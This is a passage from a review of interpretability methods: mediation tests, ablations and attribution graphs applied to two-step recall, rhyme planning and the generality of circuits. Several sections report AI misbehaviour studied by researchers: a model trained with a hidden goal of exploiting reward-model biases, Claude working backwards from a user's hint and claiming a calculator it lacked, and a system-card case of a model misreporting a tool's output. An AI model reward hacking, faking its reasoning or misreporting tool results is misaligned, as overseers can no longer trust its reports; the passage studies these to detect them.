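A path from A through B to the output implies that A affects the output by changing B. A mediation test checks this by suppressing A while holding B at its normal value.

Suppose suppressing A lowers the answer's logit by 4. The researcher then suppresses A again, but restores B's contribution to what it was on the unaltered prompt and lets everything else respond. The logit now falls by only 1. That fall of 1 doesn't depend on any change in B. If the effects add, the other 3 passes through B.

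A further run checks this condition. The researcher leaves A alone and sets B to the value it took when A was suppressed. If the effects add, the logit should fall by 3. Here are the results we would see in that case and in one where A and B can partly replace each other:

| Intervention | Fall in logit if effects add | Fall in logit if A and B partly replace each other |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress A, let B respond | 4 | 4 |
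| Suppress A, hold B at its normal value | 1 | 1 |
| Leave A alone, lower B | 3 | 1 |

The first two runs are identical in both cases. In the right-hand column, changing A or B alone causes a loss of 1 and changing both causes a loss of 4, so the remaining loss of 2 occurs only when both change. It would then be misleading to say that three quarters of A's effect passes through B, because losing B alone causes only a quarter of the loss that suppressing A does.

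With self-repair, holding the middle step fixed makes the fall larger instead of smaller. In the earlier example, removing P alone had no effect, but removing P while holding the backup R at zero produced a fall of 4.

This kind of test would resolve questions that the case studies left open. For Michael Jordan, suppressing the name while holding the basketball features at their normal values would show how much of the name's effect reaches "basketball" by other routes. For Dallas, holding the Texas features fixed would help estimate the effect of the memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

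Holding B fixed is difficult because researchers have to identify B with a transcoder, which may capture only part of the signal the model passes on. The uncaptured part would still fall when they suppress A, so B would seem to carry less than it does. If holding B fixed makes no difference, either the path doesn't run through B or the feature poorly matches what the model uses. Cutting the connection between two layers, as in the XOR network, can help distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on a particular feature.

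### Matching experiments to ambiguities

Each experiment below addresses a different doubt, so the right one depends on which explanation a researcher most needs to rule out.

| What is unclear | Deciding experiment | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a path changes nothing: is it irrelevant, or does another path suffice? | Remove it together with the suspected alternative | If each removal alone is harmless but the joint one destroys the behaviour, either path suffices |
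| Was the alternative path already working? | Remove the first path and hold the alternative at its original value | A fall in the output points to self-repair, no fall to redundancy |
| Does A act through B? | Suppress A with B held fixed, then change B alone | A smaller fall with B fixed supports the path; if the two falls don't add up to the total, B has no definite share |
| Do the features carry something particular to this prompt? | Swap in their values from other prompts | No change suggests a constant signal; a specific, predicted new answer suggests that they carry the content |
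| Would any features have had this effect? | Alter random features, matched for number and layer, with the same search over doses and layers | A similar effect means that the chosen features are nothing special |
| Does a feature act by changing where heads attend? | Repeat the intervention with attention free to respond | A different result means that attention matters to the effect |
| Does the effect depend on an extreme dose? | Lower the feature in steps from its normal value to zero, then below | An effect that appears only at extreme values says little about the original answer |

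The order of these experiments affects how much work they take. Random controls and graded doses need only more runs of an existing intervention, so researchers have little reason to omit them. A joint ablation requires a guess about the other path, and a mediation test requires a guess about the middle step. An attribution graph can supply these guesses, except when the other path is a backup that was inactive on the original prompt.

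### Does intervention turn a graph into a finding?

Šekrst and Geld make intervention the standard for explanations of this kind because it can refute what a graph proposes. They accept that it is limited because the altered features still belong to the transcoder. They also argue that the standard doesn't scale, because every graph takes a great deal of human effort, while a production model has millions of features and people use it billions of times a day.

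Intervention results can support claims of very different strength. When Haiku answers "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" after a feature swap, that is good evidence that the swapped features can determine which state's capital it names, but it doesn't establish how much the original answer depended on them. In the XOR network, the usual intervention even produced the result predicted by a route that the network doesn't use. A successful intervention rules out the explanations that predicted a different result, so we learn more from it if some of those explanations were plausible.

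The scaling argument is weaker than it looks if it is about the work of intervening. Senthil Kumar ran 169,476 pair ablations, and Birardi and Paulo used software to form the groups for their swaps between states. Researchers also don't need to examine every use of a model. They could test a sample of prompts, as factories test samples of their products, though they would probably miss rare prompts, which may matter most for safety.

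Exhaustive testing, however, doesn't scale. A circuit with 13 connections has 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets. One with 400 connections has 79,800 pairs and $2^{400}$ subsets, too many for any computer to test. Senthil Kumar made exhaustive tests possible by training the models until their circuits were small, but the results apply to the original model only to the extent that training left its mechanism unchanged.

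Good predictions are also hard to automate. In the medical-advice experiment, software formed five groups, but three did not behave as predicted, and a person still had to work out why.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that validating a mechanism behind a behaviour doesn't guarantee reliable control over that behaviour, and that it is hard to tell whether other mechanisms also produce it. If mechanisms P and Q can each produce the behaviour alone, an engineer who correctly identifies P and disables it will see no change.

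## Which published findings have held up under intervention?

Researchers have tested the two-step answer to the Dallas question more thoroughly than most findings from attribution graphs. It has held up in several models, with both neurons and transcoder features, though we still don't know how much of the answer depends on the two steps. Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku has also held up, but newer work suggests that a model can rhyme without planning the line. Other claims, including two in Anthropic's assessment of a 2026 model, still depend mostly on reading the graph.

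### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To make Haiku answer "Sacramento", Lindsey and colleagues swapped in California features from a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. The graph for that prompt had the same structure as the Dallas graph, with Oakland, California and Sacramento in place of Dallas, Texas and Austin. They made similar swaps with other places, including some that were not US states. The features for those non-state places had to be stronger to change the answer, and the researchers suggest that they fit less naturally into the mechanism.

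A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento", so the swaps are good evidence for the second step, from the state to its capital. They don't show how strong the memorised link is on the unaltered prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues report in their joint post that the graph for Gemma-2 2B has direct paths from Dallas to Austin as well as the two-step one. When Hanna and colleagues replaced Texas with California in that model, "Austin" still had a probability of 9%. The direct paths could account for this, but so could Texas features that the transcoder missed.

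A result from only one city could also reflect a lucky choice. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 questions of this type for Gemma-2 2B, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. A language model read short descriptions of the features in each graph and sorted them into groups, so the researchers didn't choose the features by hand. It found a group for the middle step in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, the software missed the right features even though they were present, and the third graph had none.

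Patel and colleagues then set each group of features to zero or doubled it. Zeroing lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling raised it, whether or not Gemma had originally answered correctly. These changes are much smaller than the negative multiples in the Haiku experiments, so they are better evidence that the features contribute at their normal strength. The result for wrong answers also suggests that Gemma often represents the right state or country, but too weakly to answer with its capital. The researchers altered the middle step and not the city, so they tested only the second half of the path.

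### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise, writing most of the line for its sense and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These had positive edges to features at the end of the line that promote the word "rabbit". If the graph is right, Haiku had candidate words ready before it wrote the line.

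The researchers suppressed the planned words and the rhyme sound at the line break, and put other words and sounds in their place. The probabilities for the final word changed as predicted from the graph. They also tried one intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This intervention had an effect only at the line break. If the "green" feature simply made Haiku more likely to write "green" wherever they added it, adding it just before the last word should have worked too.

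A planned rhyme should also affect the words that lead up to it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features at the line break promote features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit". In further tests, they sampled 500 rewrites of the whole line per experiment, and the structure of the line changed to lead up to the new word.

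"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when "rabbit" or "green" was injected in a random sample of 25 poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. With "green" injected after a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The injected words often broke the rhyme, so this test shows that Haiku writes its line towards a word represented at the line break, but not that it chose the word for its sound.

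The 70% also doesn't measure how often Haiku plans when nobody intervenes. Only about half of the poems had features for a planned word, and injecting a word may work equally well in the others. The suppression tests are better evidence of ordinary planning, because they suppress features that were already active before the intervention.

A second method, which does not use a transcoder, also supports the finding that the plan is located at the line break. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues with a natural language autoencoder, which converts a model's internal state into an English description and back. At the line break of a couplet, the description included an intention to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", converted both descriptions back into states, and added the difference between them to the model's state. The model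 then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, describes a test of the same carrot couplet using an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe internal states in words. At the line break, the oracle predicted a punchline about a rabbit. This suggests that Opus 4.6 has information about the rhyme at the same point, but without an intervention we can't tell whether it uses that information to write the line.

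### What counts as planning?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains why finding a future word inside a model is not enough. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, we could easily predict a later number from its internal state, but it needs no plan to write the sequence. Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions, both about causes:

- Forward planning: an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later.
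- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write words beforehand that make the planned word fit.

Suppose a model already represents "Austin" when it reaches "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from saying "Austin" later, the first condition holds. The second probably doesn't, because the model would write "is" before any capital. Haiku meets both conditions in the carrot couplet, because changing the planned word changed both the end of the line and the words before it.

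An experiment with short stories shows that a classifier can predict a model's output from an internal state that has little effect on that output. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. For some models, a small classifier could predict the animal fairly well from the internal state at the end of the request. But when the researchers replaced that state with the one from another story, the models switched to the other story's animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

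### Small plans in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences in which a small word depends on the next one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". In a sentence about five dogs, four of which leave, it has to write "is" before "1". They also measured how often each model could rhyme a couplet.

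| Model size | Chooses "an" when it is right | Chooses "is" when it is right | Rhymes a couplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | never | almost never | usually fails |
| 4B | sometimes | just under half the time | less often than the larger models |
| 8B | more often | always | over half the time |
| 14B | over 80% of the time | always | about 60% of the time |

The smaller models' failures are not failures of arithmetic. They could work out that one dog remained, but wrote "there are 1 dog".

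In the graphs, features for the planned word activated features for the right article. Zeroing the planned-word features reduced the probability of "an". Hanna and Ameisen also did the opposite, multiplying these features by five on sentences that the models had got wrong. The probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying the same number of random features did not raise it.

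Most of the effect that a feature such as "accountant" has on the choice of "an" passes through other features, as the graph indicates. To check whether such features promote the article directly, the researchers repeated both interventions while holding all other features fixed. Zeroing then did less harm, and boosting lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. This is a form of the mediation test that the Dallas and Michael Jordan experiments lacked.

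The result did not extend to Spanish. No model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and altering the planned-word features had little effect. There were few such features, and some responded to the English word for the planned noun. The researchers suspect Qwen-3 is not good enough at Spanish.

### Rhyming without preparing the line

For couplets, the graphs of the larger Qwen models show a simpler process than Haiku's, and one that starts later. The models write most of the second line with little sign of a plan. A few words before the end, "near the end of a line" features become active and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads retrieve the rhyme sound, which then promotes a rhyming word.

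Interventions supported each part of this account. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "near the end" features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon. When they suppressed those features, the same models' accuracy fell below 20% on couplets they had originally rhymed correctly. Redirecting the five attention heads most affected by this suppression away from the first line also reduced accuracy, though by less. This last test checks a part of the account that a standard graph leaves out.

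To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and added the rhyme sound from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That rate is modest, but the 14B model rhymes only about 60% of the time without intervention. The larger models therefore seem to plan ahead.

The test for backward planning compared two versions of the second line, one that the model wrote with the new rhyme sound added and one that it wrote normally. The researchers removed the last word from both and asked the model to finish them, with the new sound still added. If the model had prepared the line for the new rhyme, the first version should have led to it more often, but the new rhyme was equally likely after either version. Without the added sound, the first version still led to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the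 time, so that line can't have been tailored closely to the new rhyme.

Despite this result, Qwen may sometimes prepare for a rhyme. The features represent sounds rather than specific words, and many words share a sound, so a line may need little preparation. In a few couplets, the 14B model also had features for a specific word, such as "night", before it reached that word. When the researchers boosted features like this in ordinary prose, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit, such as "in the night". The effect was sensitive to how strongly the features were boosted, and few outputs contained the word, led up to it properly and made sense.

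The Qwen results don't contradict the finding about Haiku, because they come from different models, and Hanna and Ameisen note that Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with complex planning tasks. But the results do limit what we can infer from Haiku's planning. The ability to rhyme doesn't show that a model plans its lines, and a model that plans ahead to choose "an" may not plan ahead to rhyme a couplet. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn planning piece by piece, starting with the cases that matter most for predicting text. They studied one family of models, so planning may appear at different sizes in other families.

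### Written reasoning that differs from the traced steps

Haiku's written explanation of how it got an answer may not match its graph. When it was asked how it had added 36 and 59, its reply described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph for that conversation contained the same features for last digits and approximate sums as the graph for the sum alone. Interventions support the paths through these features for the sum alone, but their role in the longer conversation is inferred from the graph.

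Lindsey and colleagues looked for the same kind of gap in three maths problems where Haiku wrote out its working:

- To find the square root of 0.64, Haiku wrote that it would take the square root of 64, and the graph showed it doing so.
- To find the cosine of 23,423, Haiku claimed to use a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph and concluded that it was guessing.
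- In the third problem, Haiku had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5. The user mentioned having worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In the graph, features for 4 and for dividing by 5 led to 0.8, which Haiku then presented as the cosine.

The researchers tested the third path by intervention. Suppressing each group of features weakened the later groups, and suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the number in the user's hint, Haiku's working consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, however, Haiku reached the right answer regardless of the hint, after some second-guessing.

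Changing the hint is a strong test because it doesn't depend on a transcoder. It shows that the hint determines the result, but not that Haiku got the result by dividing by 5. The evidence for the division comes from the feature interventions. Together, the two kinds of test support the claim that Haiku worked backwards from the hint.

The claim about the calculator example is much weaker because it depends on the absence of a calculation from the graph. The calculation could be in the error nodes, or in features that pruning removed. Lindsey and colleagues concede that Haiku may have used computations they can't see. For example, it could have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1. The claim that Haiku guessed at random therefore needs more evidence, although we can tell without a graph that it didn't use a calculator.

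The graph also doesn't show why Haiku attended to the hint in the third problem, because attention was frozen. The researchers designed these problems with a good idea of what they would find, so spotting false reasoning in ordinary use would be harder. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) addresses that problem by tracing graphs from selected tokens in a model's reasoning.

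### A hidden goal that researchers had planted

Researchers who trace a language model rarely know in advance what they should find, but Marks and colleagues had trained a model with a known hidden goal. Its goal was to get high scores from the reward models that score answers during training, including by exploiting biases they supposedly had. One of these invented biases favored poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

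Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 of their short test conversations, but in only one when they gave the same questions without the conversation format. In the graph for an unrequested extra verse, this and related features combined with poetry features to make its opening words more likely. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%.

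This result is more convincing than most because the researchers had an independent reason, from the model's training, to expect such a mechanism. But features that are active in every conversation could also supply a general signal that the model needs to add anything after a finished answer. Suppressing them in conversations where the model adds something ordinary and useful would help rule that out. The researchers also knew what kind of goal to look for, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have discovered an unknown one.

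### Replications in open models

The joint post describes several other attempts to repeat such findings outside Anthropic. In one, Hanna and Mueller studied how Llama-3.2 1B processes "Because the suspect changed the file". The file is what the suspect changed if the sentence continues with "he was arrested", but it is the subject of the next clause if the sentence continues with "was discarded". They found features that mark where a clause ends and which word is its subject. Changing these features changed how the model continued the sentence, so their interpretation of the features has causal support.

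The joint post gives no intervention result for Goodfire's interpretation of how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 11. In this interpretation of the graph, some features responded only to starting years close to 11 and promoted larger numbers, while others promoted large numbers whatever the year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

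Goodfire's account differs somewhat from Hanna and colleagues' earlier account of the same behaviour, mainly because so many of the features respond to only a narrow range of years. Lindsey and colleagues think this is probably a consequence of how sparse transcoders learn to represent a computation. A similar doubt applies to rhyming. To rhyme with "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". They may really combine several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split a single rule into several features.

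These replications support the method more than the specific findings about Haiku. Smaller models often lack the more interesting behaviours, and the joint post describes many of their mechanisms as less exciting. The Dallas path is an exception because it appears in both Haiku and smaller models. Rhyme planning like Haiku's has not yet appeared reliably in the open models that Hanna and Ameisen tested.

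### Graphs in a 2026 system card

The system card for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published with the model to describe its abilities and risks, uses attribution graphs to investigate two kinds of worrying behaviour. These graphs used a crosscoder instead of a transcoder. A crosscoder is a related type of dictionary that covers several layers at once.

In one test, Anthropic gave Opus a tool that returned a wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491. Opus reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether Opus meant to mislead the user. The graph instead suggested that Opus had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that attention to this earlier result outweighed attention to the tool's output when it wrote its reply.

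Two other methods gave less reassuring results about what happened after Opus wrote "491". An activation oracle described Opus's state as that of an assistant giving a deceptive answer. When the researchers had Opus write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?". Anthropic concludes that Opus did not insert the number to deceive, but then recognised that its report was misleading.

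In the second case, which came from training, Opus repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but then wrote 48, and became increasingly agitated. The training data wrongly marked 48 as correct, so that answer was rewarded. In an attribution graph, the "48" traced back to a "say 48" feature that was active while Opus read the problem, and an activation oracle described 48 as the problem's standard answer. Anthropic infers that Opus had memorised the wrong answer.

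The card doesn't report an intervention on the traced path in either case. The explanation for 48 is still fairly strong, because the training included a faulty reward that could have led Opus to memorise that number. The explanation for 491 has no such support, and it matters more because Anthropic used it to argue against deliberate deception. According to Šekrst and Geld, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined a case in which a model ignored a rigged tool. Their autoencoder's description, like the attribution graph, pointed to an answer the model had worked out earlier. Agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either alone, but both could have detected an earlier answer that was present but unused.

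Anthropic did intervene elsewhere in the same assessment, when it suppressed representations of being tested and repeated its behavioural audits. It could test the 491 explanation similarly, by suppressing the earlier answer in the user's message. If the explanation is right, Opus should then report the 492 that the tool returned.

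## Does a path traced on one prompt hold for other prompts?

Even a path that interventions have confirmed explains only how a model handled one prompt, because most of the numbers in an attribution graph are specific to that prompt. An edge is the source feature's activation times a virtual weight, and the activation changes with the text. If the virtual weight is 0.5, an activation of 3 on one prompt gives an edge of 1.5, while an activation of 1 on another gives 0.5. An edge through an attention head also depends on where the head attended. A head that puts 80% of its attention on "Dallas" in one sentence may put 5% on it when the question is reworded. The error nodes are also specific to the prompt, so they can't be reused on another.

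Interventions have the same limit, because researchers alter the MLP outputs recorded on that prompt and usually keep the attention patterns fixed as recorded. Ameisen and colleagues think circuit research should aim for connections that are valid on every input, but they describe their own graphs as only "locally valid".

To go beyond a single prompt, researchers can make many graphs, as Patel and colleagues did with 100 questions about capitals, or look for prompt-independent connections between features.

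### Reading connections from the weights

One part of an edge stays the same from prompt to prompt, apart from rescaling by normalisation. When feature $i$ acts directly through the residual stream on a later feature $j$ at the same token position, this part is the virtual weight $V_{ij}$, which depends only on the transcoder. Computing it for every pair of features should give a map of the whole replacement model, but many of the strongest connections make no sense. For example, Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, and many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

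The researchers attribute this to interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. The researchers checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in that sample. Some of these pairs might be active together in a larger sample, so the researchers call the result suggestive.

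The co-activation correction described earlier, called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution), is meant to remove this interference. A simpler version, ERA, counts the source's activation only where the target is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij}$$

Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so TWERA gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. Four invented connections show what it does:

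| Connection | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation of the source | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features that work together | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Interference | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A source that always switches the target off | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| A very weak link between features that are often active together | 0.02 | 100 | 2 |

TWERA made the list for the game feature much easier to interpret. It kept the connections to another game-naming feature and to one for ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated connections. The third row shows its weakness with suppression, and the last row shows another problem. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together. Two features can occur together because a third activates both, in which case a high value is weak evidence of a link between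 them. Both corrections also leave out connections through attention heads.

### All 10,000 sums

Global weights worked much better for addition. Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums, and most of the connections among these features made sense. Features for the two numbers fed lookup features such as _6 + _9, which fed features for properties of the sum. Features for "a number ending in 5" received input from lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other pairs whose sum ends in 5. The path traced for 36 + 59 is therefore one case of a more general arrangement.

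The map also shows that almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers, which a single graph can't show. Until then, Haiku's features represent partial results, such as a last digit or a rough size, and many of these features directly promote answers that match those results.

Because addition is a closed domain, researchers can list every input of interest and restrict the map to features that are active on at least one of them. This removes most interference without the co-activation correction, so the map can keep suppressive connections. Global weights cover only connections within one position, but this matters less for addition because Haiku combines the numbers at the equals sign, where most of the interesting connections are.

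These weights still describe the replacement model. They show which routes it can use for any sum, while the interventions on Haiku tested the routes for 36 + 59. A next step would be to repeat those interventions on a random sample of the other 9,999 sums.

Few other tasks have a complete list of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues found global connections mostly difficult to understand, with some exceptions outside arithmetic. For example, the global inputs to features for harmful requests in general included features for many specific kinds of harm.

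### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

We can't always compare two graphs by checking whether the same features appear in both, because a feature may be active on only some of the prompts where we would expect it. To test how general features are, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". They found no "say during" feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because it represents one kind of context in which "during" is likely.

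Suppose the path on one prompt runs through feature 1, the path on another runs through feature 2, and both features promote "during". The two graphs have no step in common, although the model may be doing the same thing both times. If a researcher groups both features into a "say during" supernode, the paths match, but the match depends on that grouping. The researcher could test the grouping by replacing feature 1 with feature 2 on the first prompt and checking whether the later steps stay the same.

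A larger transcoder makes such comparisons harder. Ameisen and colleagues found that features became less general as the CLT grew, although larger CLTs capture more of the model's computation. A general feature can also be inactive on cases that have their own features. For example, a dictionary with separate features for New York and Los Angeles may have a "US cities" feature that is inactive on those two. A path through that feature would then appear in a graph about Chicago but not in one about New York, even if the model processes both cities the same way.

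### Changing the city but not the question

Birardi and Paulo measured how many features two graphs share when their prompts ask the same kind of question about different things. Their measure, Jaccard overlap, divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either graph. If two graphs have 100 features each and share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43.

| Kind of question | Overlap, all layers | Early layers | Late layers |
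|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Founders of companies | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Authors of books | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Painters | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

All the overall figures are well above chance. They seem to measure the effect of changing the state, although the researchers present them as a test of different wordings. The researchers count 1,225 pairs for the states, which is the number of pairs among 50 states. Some of the overlap in early layers is expected, because prompts of one kind share most of their words and early features tend to respond to particular words.

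The overlap also varies from pair to pair. In Gemma-2 2B, the graphs for the Dallas and Oakland prompts, which were used in the best-known swap in Haiku, overlapped more than those for about 93% of pairs of states. Someone who looked only at that pair would overestimate how much the graphs have in common.

A feature that appears in two graphs can play a different role in each. For the states, 77% of shared features got the same label in both graphs. For another 16%, the label changed to suit the question, for example from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento". Such a feature probably promotes capitals or place names in general, since it can't be specific to either city, and the label from a single prompt was too narrow. For books, 40% of shared features got unrelated labels, though the researchers think this is probably because their software had trouble matching literary names.

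Their swaps are a better test of whether features keep their function, because they take features from one prompt's graph and activate them on another prompt. The swaps redirected 72.8% of answers about state capitals, 77.8% about authors, 41.7% about founders and 18.9% about painters. Random features redirected at most 7.6%, on the founders. For these rates, the combination of feature groups could vary from pair to pair. When the state and capital groups were used for every pair of states, the rate was 43.6%. Features for a state and its capital thus often work on a prompt about another state, but a combination that works for one pair may fail for another.

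### One circuit, several mechanisms

Another approach is to score a model's connections on many prompts, average the scores and keep the strongest connections as the circuit for the task. The average can hide differences between prompts. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) demonstrates this by mixing prompts from two tasks. Its circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs rather than transcoder features, but averaging attribution graphs could cause the same problem.

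In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, they mixed sums with prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask what one of the boxes contains. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness, where 1 again means that the circuit does as well as the whole model:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
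| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits from the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts, so the two tasks seem to rely on different mechanisms. But the single circuit found using the mixed data works on both. It shares 15% of its connections with only the sums circuit, 55% with only the boxes circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. It looks like two mechanisms combined, which can't be seen from its high faithfulness.

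Even within a single task, a circuit found on one kind of prompt may not work on another. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on each other's prompts. In 7 pairs neither did, and in 86 only one did. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for adding three. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

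A path confirmed for the first box may therefore not hold for the last one, although a person would call both questions the same task. To find such differences, the researchers used software to group prompts according to which connections mattered for each one. The software separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, but on the other pairs its groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The groups are a reasonable guide to which prompts to test next, but they don't replace the tests.

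### Predicting mistakes from the shape of a graph

If individual features vary so much between prompts, the overall shape of a graph might be easier to compare. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used this shape to predict whether a step in a model's written reasoning was wrong. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with PLTs and made a graph for each step. They summarised each pruned graph as numbers, such as how many features were active in each layer, how strongly they were active, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on labelled examples to predict mistakes from these numbers.

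They tested it on arithmetic, on true-or-false logic expressions, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The scores below give the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Classifier using graphs | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
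| Logic expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The other methods used the model's output probabilities or its internal states without a graph. The graphs contain extra information about mistakes, but the classifier would still be a poor way to detect them. To catch 95% of wrong steps, it also has to flag 37% of the correct ones in arithmetic and 79% in logic. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong, so among 10,000 steps it would catch 19 of the 20 mistakes and wrongly flag about 7,900 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say that the method takes too much computation for everyday checking, and they intend it as a research tool.

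They also trained the classifier on one task and tested it on the others, and concluded that the signs of a mistake are highly specific to each domain. A graph of faulty arithmetic looks different from one of faulty logic, so these results give no evidence of a general pattern in faulty reasoning.

A graph can predict a model's mistakes well even if it misrepresents the model's computation, because prediction only requires some property of the graph that differs between the model's right and wrong steps. In the XOR network, the CLT's lookup table had a feature with an edge to the answer exactly when the whole expression was true. A classifier could use the presence of that edge to predict the network's output perfectly, even though the network computes its answer differently.

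That property may have little to do with how the mistake happened. Harder problems might activate more features and also lead to more mistakes, in which case counting features would help predict mistakes even if none of the features caused one. Comparing right and wrong steps of equal difficulty helps rule this out. Some numbers in the summary, such as the model's confidence in its final token, don't describe the steps. But confidence alone predicted mistakes much less well, so it can't explain most of the result.

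Zhao and colleagues therefore also used the classifier to guide changes to individual transcoder features, and report that this corrected some of the model's faulty reasoning. These experiments, which they call exploratory, are evidence that the features can affect whether a step is correct, not just help predict it. But changing a feature can fix a mistake that the feature didn't cause, for instance by pushing the model towards the right answer in some other way. The evidence that a feature caused a mistake would be stronger if activating it at an ordinary strength produced the same mistake in steps that the model normally gets right. This test would also have to work in the original Llama, because the researchers analysed a version with transcoders in place of its MLPs.
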